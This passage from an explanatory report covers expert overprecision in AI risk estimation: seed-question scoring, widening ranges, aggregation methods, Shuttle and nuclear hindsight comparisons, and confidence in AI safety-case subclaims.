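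4. The score is a p-value, the chance that a calibrated expert would have a divergence at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows the scores of the two hypothetical experts who estimated the costs of twenty cyberattacks. The first expert's ranges were much too narrow. In this example, five of the ten costs she missed were above her ranges and five were below. The second expert's ranges were very wide, but he always guessed too low.

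| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| First expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Second expert | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.0000005 |

The second expert's hit rate is 100%, but he scores even worse than the first because all twenty costs are above his median. The score alone doesn't distinguish a narrow range from a misplaced one, so analysts should also report the counts, which do.

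### Why accuracy is not enough

An expert can be statistically accurate but give ranges too wide to be of much use. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the example of estimating what share of a population has been exposed to a hazard. A 90% range from 3% to 90% gives a decision maker much less information than one from 5% to 10%.

The classical model therefore includes an information score, which measures how far an expert's distribution is from a flat one. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then extends it at both ends by 10% of its length. If rᵢ is the share of this interval that lies in the expert's bin i,

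information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

averaged over the questions. When the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst works on a log scale instead.

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55. One whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. The score doesn't depend on whether the range contains the true value, so overprecise experts score highly. A high information score is useful only if the expert is also accurate. Cooke multiplies the accuracy and information scores to set each expert's weight. Accuracy dominates the product because it varies between experts by many orders of magnitude, while information usually varies by a factor of less than three.

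The information score measures how concentrated the probability is, so a wide range can score as high as a narrow one. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. Anyone interested in the tail should look at the ranges themselves.

Most experts do badly on accuracy. Cooke reports in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 scored above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests. In 33 of those studies, Colson and Cooke found that about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing, since Colson and Cooke also describe research in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance.

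### What ten questions can show

Most studies use about ten seed questions, because experts' time is limited. Suppose an analyst flags any expert whose 90% ranges contain six or fewer of the ten true answers. A calibrated expert has a 1.3% chance of being flagged, but an expert whose ranges contain the true answer 70% of the time in the long run has only a 35% chance. The table shows how much adding questions would help, with the threshold set each time to flag about 1% of calibrated experts.

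| Seed questions | Misses needed to flag an expert | Calibrated experts flagged | Flagged if true hit rate is 70% | Flagged if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 35% | 83% |
| 20 | 6 | 1.1% | 58% | 98% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.9% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A ten-question test finds most of the worst experts, but it misses many whose ranges are still narrow enough to distort a catastrophe model. In the invented example, experts with a 70% hit rate made the estimated chance of exceeding $1bn about fifty times too small, and nearly two thirds of them would pass this test. Flagging experts after three misses would catch 62% of them, but it would also flag 7% of calibrated experts.

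Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions reveal only gross differences. A calibrated expert should have half an answer in each outer bin, which is impossible, so the highest possible score is 0.83 instead of 1. Hanea and Nane also warn against giving much weight to small differences between scores. They compare two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions and differed only in four medians. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, although both were well calibrated.

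Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions when there are up to 35 questions of interest and the experts can spare a day or more. That would add a lot of work for experts like SaferAI's, who each already had 50 estimates to make. Recruiting more experts doesn't replace asking more seed questions, because one surprising answer can fall outside every expert's range.

### Why seeds cannot test the far tail

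Suppose the analyst also asks for a 99.9th percentile, which the truth should exceed once in 1,000 questions. An expert who misses ten times as often still has a 90% chance of no misses in ten questions. To show with 95% confidence that her miss rate is no higher than one in 1,000, the analyst would need about 3,000 questions without a miss, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would achieve that only 5% of the time. The 58 studies that Cooke reviews used 693 seed questions in total.

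The size of a miss gives some extra evidence about the tail, but Cooke's accuracy score ignores it, counting a true value just above the 95th percentile the same as one ten times higher. If an expert's range runs from a third of her median to three times it and her uncertainty is lognormal, a true value ten times the upper end should occur less than once in five million questions. One miss of that size would be strong evidence that either her range or the lognormal shape is wrong, so it's worth recording how far outside the range each true value falls.

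### Seed questions for AI risk

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are on the same subject as the questions of interest and whose answers don't exist yet. Their last resort is to ask about past facts from a neighbouring subject. Colson and Cooke suggest looking for seed questions in forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of existing data.

In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would be worth if ships had never brought the species in. Nobody can observe that world, just as nobody can observe this year's cybercrime without AI. But the experts also answered 13 seed questions about quantities whose values US agencies later published, such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. All nine were well qualified, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

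For a model of AI-aided cyberattack, there are three obvious sources of seeds:

- **Benchmark results** are plentiful and arrive quickly. An expert could predict the next leading system's score on Cybench, for example. However, forecasters in Epoch AI's survey predicted benchmarks better than effects in the wider world, so experts may look better calibrated on these questions than they are on the model's inputs.
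- **Incident counts** are closer to the inputs. An expert could predict how many ransomware attacks an agency will list in its next report. The answer also depends on how many victims report attacks, which isn't the knowledge the model needs.
- **Uplift trials** compare people who have help from AI with people who don't. Trials with unpublished results would test the most relevant judgment, which is how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success. But trials are slow and expensive, and each one supplies only a few answers.

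A mixture of seed questions seems best, partly because Cooke's score treats the questions as independent. Ten questions about AI capabilities may depend mostly on the general pace of progress. Suppose the ten questions fall into two groups of five, and an expert's 90% ranges within a group either all contain the truth or all miss it. A calibrated expert then has a 19% chance of at least four misses, compared with 1.3% if the questions were independent, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that her ranges are too narrow.

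The seeds should also have the same format as the real questions, so experts who choose their own confidence levels for the inputs should do so for the seeds. If language models stand in for experts, the seeds' answers should have appeared after the models' training data ends, and the models should not be able to look them up.

### Whether skill on seeds carries over

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Cooke tested a weaker claim, that some experts are consistently better than others, by randomly reassigning the answers among the experts 1,000 times in each of 58 panels. A real panel's average accuracy score was typically higher than about 76% of its shuffled versions, compared with the 50% expected if experts differed only by luck. Cooke estimates that luck could still explain the differences in a fifth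 to a quarter of the panels.

This evidence only compares performance on some seed questions with performance on others. Researchers can rarely check whether the skill carries over to the quantities of interest, because those seldom become known in time. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect it to carry over to a different kind of task. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. An expert who passes a seed test may therefore still be a poor judge of the correlations that matter so much in an AI risk model.

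The gap between seed questions and the questions a model needs answered is even wider for catastrophes, because seeds have to be about ordinary events in the near future. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on such events had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. A seed test is therefore better for finding bad experts than for certifying good ones. There is little reason to trust an expert's range for a disaster if their ranges miss half of next quarter's incident counts, but an expert who passes may only know the familiar part of the subject well.

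### Checks that need no known answers

Disagreement between experts can prove that some ranges are wrong. Two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the true value. More generally, the analyst can find the value that lies inside the most ranges. If no value lies inside more than five of nine experts' ranges, then at least four ranges miss the true value, whatever it is, and the hit rate on that question is at most 56%. A low upper limit on one question could be bad luck, but if the average upper limit over many unrelated questions is well below 90%, the panel's ranges are too narrow.

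This check can't detect overprecision when experts agree. If all nine give narrow ranges around the same wrong figure, the upper limit is still 100%. SaferAI's comparison of range width with distance from the group's average has the same weakness. False alarms are also possible because experts may have read the question differently.

**Asking for the same quantity in two ways** tests one expert at a time. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range of $3.3m to $30m for the average damage from an attack. A few weeks later, the analyst asks her for the chance that the average is above $30m and the chance that it is below $3.3m. She should answer 5% to both questions. If she answers 15% to both, she is treating her range as a 70% range, and a lognormal distribution with 15% on each side of that range would have a 90% range of about $1.7m to $57m.

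A contradiction between an expert's two answers doesn't show which one is better, so the analyst should raise it with her. Consistent answers are weak evidence of calibration, because she may remember her first answer or hold the same mistaken belief both times.

**Comparing an expert's input ranges with her direct estimate of the total** tests both her judgment and the model. In the invented example, the four inputs imply a 90% range for annual damage of about $1.1m to $90m. Suppose one expert supplied all four inputs, but gives a range of $200,000 to $500m when asked for the total directly. Her input ranges might be too narrow by a factor of 1.8 on a log scale. Or they might be right, and the model might leave out a correlation of about 0.7 between their errors. Both explanations fit her answers exactly, so the analyst has to ask her what she had in mind.

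An expert who is equally overprecise about the inputs and the total would pass, because her answers would agree perfectly.

**Past revisions** add evidence from outside the panel. When an expert updates an estimate, her new best guess should usually fall well inside her old range, because she has learned only part of what there is to know. If her errors follow a bell curve and new evidence halves her variance, a calibrated expert's new best guess should fall outside her old 90% range only 2% of the time. If a fifth of past revisions fell outside the old ranges, that is good evidence that those ranges were too narrow.

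In the METR employee's forecast described earlier, the revised guess was far above the old 60% range. One revision is only weak evidence that ranges are too narrow, but many AI forecasters now publish their updates, so analysts could collect a useful number of them.

The direction of revisions matters as well. A calibrated expert shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, so five in a row in the same direction should happen only about one time in 16. A run like that suggests that the expert's best guess was too high or too low.

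Of the four checks, only examining past revisions can reveal an error that the whole panel shares, and only if relevant evidence has arrived. If nothing has happened to test an estimate of a catastrophe, experts may hardly change it for years, and their old ranges would look wide enough even if they were too narrow.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA has compared its early accident estimates with what it learned later. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the agency's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at earlier points in the programme. The table compares some of the results, as reported in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), with earlier estimates. The managers' and engineers' figures come from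 a news report reposted on the space history site collectSPACE.

| Source of estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers in the early years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers in the early years | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Hindsight, first flight | 1 in 12 |

The managers' and engineers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, so at least one group had to be badly wrong. But the gap alone was not enough to reveal that all the estimates were too low. Even the most pessimistic early figure was only about a third of the hindsight estimate.

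Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the Shuttle's two fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They concluded that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have found at the time. Most of the difference came from causes the accidents later exposed, such as debris striking the Shuttle during launch. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

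A later assessment had a similar fault. According to National Academies Press' *Risk Management Strategy*, a 1995 study put the average risk at 1 in 131 per flight, with a 95th percentile of 1 in 76. The study left out collisions with meteoroids and orbital debris. Adding them at the highest level NASA's guideline allowed, 1 in 200, would have raised the average to 1 in 79, almost the top of the original range. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, charts hindsight risk estimates that match the Shuttle's, and all but the last (1 in 90) are higher than 1 in 76. Seed questions about how often valves and pumps fail could not have revealed that the study had left out a cause.

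Hindsight estimates can be wrong too. If the early risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the first 24 flights had only an 8% chance of all returning safely. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts who knew how the accidents happened overestimated how likely they had been. But two of the 135 Shuttle flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, about 1 in 68, which is a far higher rate than managers believed.

Benjamin and colleagues make the same comparison for nuclear power. Three accidents melted commercial reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, four times the rate that the Reactor Safety Study predicted. They raise the ratio to ten by counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents. Three events are not many, but the chance of three or more at the predicted rate was only 4%. This suggests that the study's average was too low, whereas the later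 review judged it too high. However, the study covered American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues also attribute two of the three to causes outside the study's calculations.

They also estimate the ratio between each of three rocket families' initial failure rate and the rate from causes that engineers understood. The ratio was about ten for the Molniya and Soyuz family, which the Soviet Union developed in a great hurry, and three for the American Atlas. It was about one for Delta, because its designers started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that kept failing.

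## Correcting ranges that are too narrow

An analyst can correct for experts' overly narrow ranges in four ways: questioning the experts better, giving more weight to those who did well on seed questions, combining their answers in a way that keeps their disagreement, and widening the ranges. It makes sense to apply them in that order, because the first three may each remove part of the error, and the widening should correct only for the overprecision that remains.

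### Training and better questions

Experiments described earlier found that people are less overconfident when they give each end of a range separately, or when they choose their own confidence level. Both changes take almost no extra effort. A review of one nuclear elicitation in the NRC's files praised the analysts for asking for ratios to a base case, because people find very small probabilities hard to estimate directly.

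Training takes longer. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and consists of general-knowledge quizzes with feedback, plus two techniques for checking an answer:

- **The equivalent bet test.** The trainee imagines winning $1,000 if the true value is below the upper end of her 90% range, or spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a 95% chance. If she prefers the wheel, her upper end is too low. She then does the same for the lower end.
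- **The premortem.** She assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it.

The intelligence analysts estimated the populations of large cities before and after the course. The averages that Kelly and Mandel report imply that the hit rate of the analysts' 90% ranges rose from roughly 40% to roughly 75%. Despite this large improvement, the ranges still need to be 1.43 times as wide to reach 90%. In the invented example, using such ranges uncorrected would make the estimated chance of exceeding $1bn almost 30 times too low.

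The participants also answered true-or-false questions and said how sure they were. They were underconfident on these before the course and more so after it. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence and did not teach them to recognise when they were likely to be right. Lower confidence still helps when ranges are too narrow, but the same course could worsen an expert's answer to a yes-or-no question. The study had no untrained comparison group. Most participants also took the second test within five days, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

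### Weighting experts by their seed scores

The classical model weights each expert by her combined score, the product of her accuracy and information scores, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 100%, then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The usual cut-off is the one that gives this average the best combined score on the seeds. Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0001, and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Without a cut-off, their weights are 87%, 13% and 0.04%. The expert with the most concentrated distributions has almost no influence because she was badly overprecise on the seeds.

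Performance weights tend to look good on the seed questions used to calculate them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated weights from 80% of each panel's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result that would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

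On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score because their distributions were more informative, which generally means narrower. So this evidence doesn't show that performance weighting corrects overprecision, and equal weights did slightly better on that point. Performance weighting may do more for location errors. Cooke and colleagues tested several ways of producing a single best guess. Compared with the plain average of the experts' medians, the median of the performance-weighted distribution reduced the error by 58%, and the median of the equally weighted distribution reduced it by 29%.

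The weights can also be unstable. A study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general but can't validate a particular set of weights.

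Other evidence is mixed. An early check by Clemen found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the weights to experts' forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, made under the IDEA protocol, and found that weighting can improve such judgments but that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) tried five measures of accuracy, and four favoured performance weights. The fifth overlooks important biases, so the result doesn't seem to depend on Cooke's choice of score. However, Cooke devised the classical model and co-wrote most of the studies that support it.

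Performance weights seem worth using when an analyst already has 15 or more good seed questions. With fewer, equal weights are a reasonable default, perhaps after excluding anyone whose seed answers were terrible.

### Averaging distributions or averaging percentiles

Even when analysts give experts equal weight, they can average the experts' judgments in two ways, and choosing one over the other can remove most of a tail. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the damage from a successful attack is $1m to $4m and another's is $25m to $100m.

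Averaging the two experts' distributions gives each distribution half the weight. Averaging their percentiles means taking the mean of the two 5th percentiles, the two medians and the two 95th percentiles separately. The table assumes that both distributions are lognormal.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance above $50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | $1m | $2m | $4m | almost 0 |
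| Second expert | $25m | $50m | $100m | 50% |
| Average of distributions | $1.2m | $10m | $86m | 25% |
| Average of percentiles, in dollars | $13m | $26m | $52m | 6% |
| Average of percentiles, on a log scale | $5m | $10m | $20m | 0.007% |

Averaging the two experts' distributions gives a wide range that reflects their disagreement. Averaging their percentiles on a log scale instead gives $5m to $20m, which lies entirely between the experts' own ranges. Both experts considered those values very unlikely, and the range is as narrow, in ratio terms, as either expert's own.

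Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that when an analyst averages experts' percentiles, the resulting variance is never more than the average of the experts' variances, however far apart the experts are. Averaging their distributions adds the variance between the experts' means to that average, as in SaferAI's simulations. Cooke also compared the two methods on seed questions from 49 studies. A standard statistical test rejected the accuracy of the averaged percentiles in 28 studies, and that of the equally weighted average of distributions in only two.

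For catastrophe models, averaging experts' distributions is better than averaging their percentiles, because it gives a wider forecast, which helps make up for overprecise experts' narrow ranges. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean, so expected damage doesn't change as long as the analyst averages in dollars, and argues that the narrower forecast from averaging percentiles can sometimes be better. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, point out that an average of distributions can be too wide. This can happen when each expert is already well calibrated, because their disagreement then adds unnecessary width.

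Neither method helps when all the experts share the same error.

### Widening the ranges

The analyst can now correct the overprecision that remains. The factor comes from the hit rate, as explained earlier: 1.59 for 90% ranges that contain the truth 70% of the time, and 2.44 for 50%. For a quantity such as damage, the analyst applies a factor *k* on a log scale:

new lower end = median × (lower end ÷ median)^k

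new upper end = median × (upper end ÷ median)^k

A range of $5m to $40m around a median of $10m becomes $3.3m to $91m with a factor of 1.59, and $1.8m to $295m with a factor of 2.44. The formula keeps the range lopsided. For a probability, the analyst can apply the same formula to the odds, which prevents any value from passing 100%. With a factor of 1.59, the range of 20% to 90% around Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimate of 50% would become 10% to 97%.

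The hit rate has to come from the same kind of ranges that the analyst is widening. Someone who has trained the experts and averaged their distributions should measure how often the averaged ranges contain the answers to the seed questions. Using a widening factor calculated from untrained individuals' ranges would correct the same error twice.

A single factor for the whole panel treats a careful expert like a careless one. Bayesian recalibration uses the seeds to estimate a separate factor for each expert. For each seed, the analyst calculates how far the truth was from the expert's median, in units of the standard deviation that her range implies:

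z = 1.645 × ln(truth ÷ median) / ln(upper end ÷ median)

If the truth is below the median, the analyst uses ln(median ÷ lower end) as the divisor. The values of z² should average 1 for a calibrated expert. If they average 4, her errors are twice as large as her ranges imply, and her factor is 2. But an average from ten seeds is unreliable, so the analyst combines it with what is known about experts in general:

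factor² = (n₀ × k₀² + sum of z²) / (n₀ + n)

Here k₀ is the typical factor for experts of this kind, n is the number of seeds, and n₀ is the number of seeds the analyst thinks the general evidence is worth.

Suppose k₀ is 2 and n₀ is 5. An expert whose ten values of z² add up to 10 looks perfectly calibrated, but she still gets some widening, with a factor of 1.41, because ten good answers could be luck. An overprecise expert whose values add up to 60 gets a factor of 2.31. In the invented example, the stated range for damage per success gives a 0.03% chance that the average is above $100m. After recalibration, the chance is 1.4% for the first expert and 8% for the second. These figures come from a Student t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve and allows for the analyst's uncertainty about the factor. Clemen and Lichtendahl's model, described earlier, follows the same principle.

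Hammitt and Shlyakhter's heavy-tailed curve also allows for uncertainty in the widening factor. The choice of curve matters most far from the median. Suppose 70% of the expert's ranges contain the true value. A bell curve widened by a factor of 1.59 gives a 0.0007% chance that average damage per success exceeds $1bn. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to fit the same 70% hit rate, gives 0.7%, about a thousand times as much. Ten or twenty seed questions are too few to show which curve is right, but the ever larger errors in Cooke's collection of expert forecasts favour the heavier tail.

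In a reply reproduced in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron writes that overconfidence is a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though changing the questions might help a lot. He adds that he doesn't know the literature well. Rongen and colleagues provide some support for his doubts. They took experts' estimates of five percentiles, removed two of the percentiles, and tried to predict them from the other three. Neither of the two families of curves they tried did this well. Widening a range relies on a similar extrapolation, because the analyst uses the hit rate for one range to infer the width of another.

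### How nuclear engineers handled the problem

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave ranges for its inputs. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains that a risk assessment needs results accurate only to about a factor of ten, so the study's analysts could use rough data that an ordinary reliability study would reject. Apostolakis's *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* (2007) reproduces many of these ranges, such as 1% to 10% for the chance that a plant's emergency diesel generator fails to start when needed. Analysts commonly read such bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution.

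A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis later found the study's error bounds too narrow and added, "We cannot say by how much" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). In a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report), Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed.

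The group accepted the use of expert judgment and compared it to betting odds on horses, which match the results of races well in the long run. It thought fitting lognormal curves was unlikely to have caused errors of more than a factor of two or three. It blamed the narrow bands on sparse data, weak treatment of common-cause failures, and inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one stage of the calculation to the next.

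Its most striking example concerns the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail. The study put the chance of one rod failing at one in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, it is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two estimates and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind" and would have preferred to report bounds. The error came from the way the study combined two models, so widening the range for a single rod would not have fixed it.

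The NRC accepted much of the criticism. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC as saying it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable.

Some later plant assessments reportedly kept the study's input ranges but read the 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th. This assumes that each range has a 60% chance of containing the true value, rather than 90%, and makes it 1.95 times as wide on a log scale. The diesel generator's range would become 0.3% to 30%. Its median would stay at about 3%, but its mean would double from 4% to 8%. The factor of 1.95 was also a judgment, since the review group had given no figure to support it. The practice is a precedent for correcting published ranges in AI risk models with a simple rule, but it isn't evidence that the engineers chose the right factor.

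### When the correction goes too far

If the experts were already calibrated, widening their ranges overstates the risk. In the invented example, an analyst who wrongly applied a factor of 2.44 would report a 7.9% chance of exceeding $1bn when the correct figure was 0.028%. This error is as large as the one the analyst was trying to avoid. The mistake is most likely after several other remedies have raised the hit rate.

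The mean can become implausibly large even sooner, because it grows exponentially with the square of the factor. In the example, a factor of 3 raises mean damage from $24m to about $31bn, and a factor of 4 raises it to about $16tn, roughly thirty times Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's central estimate for all cybercrime. An analyst who widens ranges should therefore set a defensible maximum for damage before calculating a mean, and report how much the mean depends on that maximum.

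Widening every range by the same factor can make the estimated risk too high or too low. In the earlier case of two calibrated experts and two overprecise ones, the correct chance of exceeding $1bn was 3.2%, but widening every range gives 7.9% with a factor of 2.44 and 1.5% with a factor of 1.59. Experts may also narrow their ranges in advance if they know that the analyst will widen them. Colson and Cooke stress that the classical model never adjusts an expert's distribution, so each expert can still recognise her own answer. An analyst who widens ranges should also publish the originals.

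A range that is too wide does less harm when data will soon arrive. In a teaching example, Apostolakis starts with a component that probably fails about three times per 1,000 hours, with a 95th percentile ten times higher. Five such components run for 100 hours each without failing. Updating with Bayes' theorem cuts the 95th percentile from 30 failures per 1,000 hours to 3.7, and the mean from 8 to 1.3. Evidence this direct would quickly correct an input range that was too wide. No such test exists for the number of criminals who will use a future AI system, so a mistake in that estimate may last for years.

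Since nobody knows the right factor, it is best to report the result for several. The table does this for the invented example, assuming the errors are independent.

| Factor | Assumed hit rate | Possible reason for using it | Mean damage | Chance above $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | The experts did well on many relevant seeds | $24m | 0.028% |
| 1.43 | 75% | The experts resemble the trained intelligence analysts | $62m | 0.8% |
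| 1.59 | 70% | The panel's ranges contained 70% of the seeds | $95m | 1.5% |
| 1.95 | 60% | The later reading of the Reactor Safety Study's ranges | $300m | 3.9% |
| 2.44 | 50% | Typical results for untrained people | $2.0bn | 7.9% |

The analyst can also work backwards from a 1% chance of exceeding $1bn. The chance reaches that level when the ranges are widened by a factor of 1.48, which corresponds to a hit rate of 73%. To decide whether the chance is above 1%, a reader only has to judge whether these experts' 90% ranges are likely to contain the true value less than 73% of the time, which is much easier than judging the probability of a catastrophe.

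### Bounds, Belief and Plausibility

Some critics would stop asking for a single probability. Lewis and colleagues recommended bounds where data were too scarce for a point estimate, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. In the invented example, if each expert's range is treated as firm limits, annual damage falls between about $120,000 and $810m. That would rule out $1bn, so bounds don't solve the problem if the experts' ranges are too narrow. Widening all four ranges by 2.44 first gives bounds of about $200 and $450bn, which are too far apart to be useful.

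In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to express ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. Judging only by the three sides seen, the probability is 1/3.

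For an AI catastrophe, each expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
- probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose one expert answers 25%, 75% and 0%, and another answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both give a probability of 25%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell that the first expert thinks she knows nearly everything relevant and the second thinks she knows almost nothing.

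Lohn then combines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 68%. The other 29% is conflict, which Yager's rule counts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the remaining weights to total 100%.

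| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The same answers of 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. Both rules also assume the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a third method, which works more like an average. He acknowledges that the choice between rules is a serious shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief than probability because they have had less practice.

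The main benefit is that analysts can see how much is unknown, which a narrow probability distribution hides. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief and disagree only about the evidence *against* catastrophe, so analysts would know to investigate that evidence.

A wider range can make it harder to decide what to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1bn, and a company can prevent it for $100m. With a probability of 15%, the expected loss is $150m and prevention is worthwhile. With a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $30m to $320m, so prevention may or may not be worthwhile. Even this assumes that the two figures are valid limits on the probability, and Lohn warns that they sometimes aren't. To decide, the company needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible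 case, and that rule alone will often determine the decision.

Overprecision can also affect these numbers. An expert who underestimates her ignorance will give a Belief and a Plausibility that are too close together, and analysts cannot yet use seed questions to measure by how much. Lohn's more modest practical advice is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. An analyst could add both questions to an ordinary elicitation with little extra work.

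## Safety cases and risk thresholds

A company deciding whether to release an AI system may use a risk estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given setting. Or it may compare the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. Overconfident judgments can lead to the wrong decision either way.

### Confidence in a chain of claims

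A safety case usually depends on many subclaims, all of which must be true. If ten subclaims are independent and a company is 99% confident in each, its confidence in the whole case should be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If each subclaim really has a 95% chance of being true, the whole case has only about a 60% chance. A reviewer could easily miss the difference between 99% and 95% in one subclaim, but across all ten it roughly quadruples the chance that the case is wrong.

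Even good forecasters make errors of this size. In the geopolitical tournament described earlier, outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. A safety case that needed ten subclaims judged that way to all hold would have a stated confidence of 60% and a true one of 35%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this arithmetic to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that if a new type of attack appears, the company will detect it and take its AI offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the company shuts the system down within one more day. Each subclaim needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence applies, and one further assumption links the three subclaims, which makes seven components.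 To be 95% confident in this part of the safety case, the company must be about 99.3% confident in every component.

Someone who is 99.3% confident in each of her judgments should be wrong about once in 140. To show with 95% confidence that her error rate is no higher than that, she would need a record of about 410 judgments without an error. Barrett and colleagues expect confidence as high as 99.3% to be very hard to achieve, and their fragment is a small part of a full safety case.

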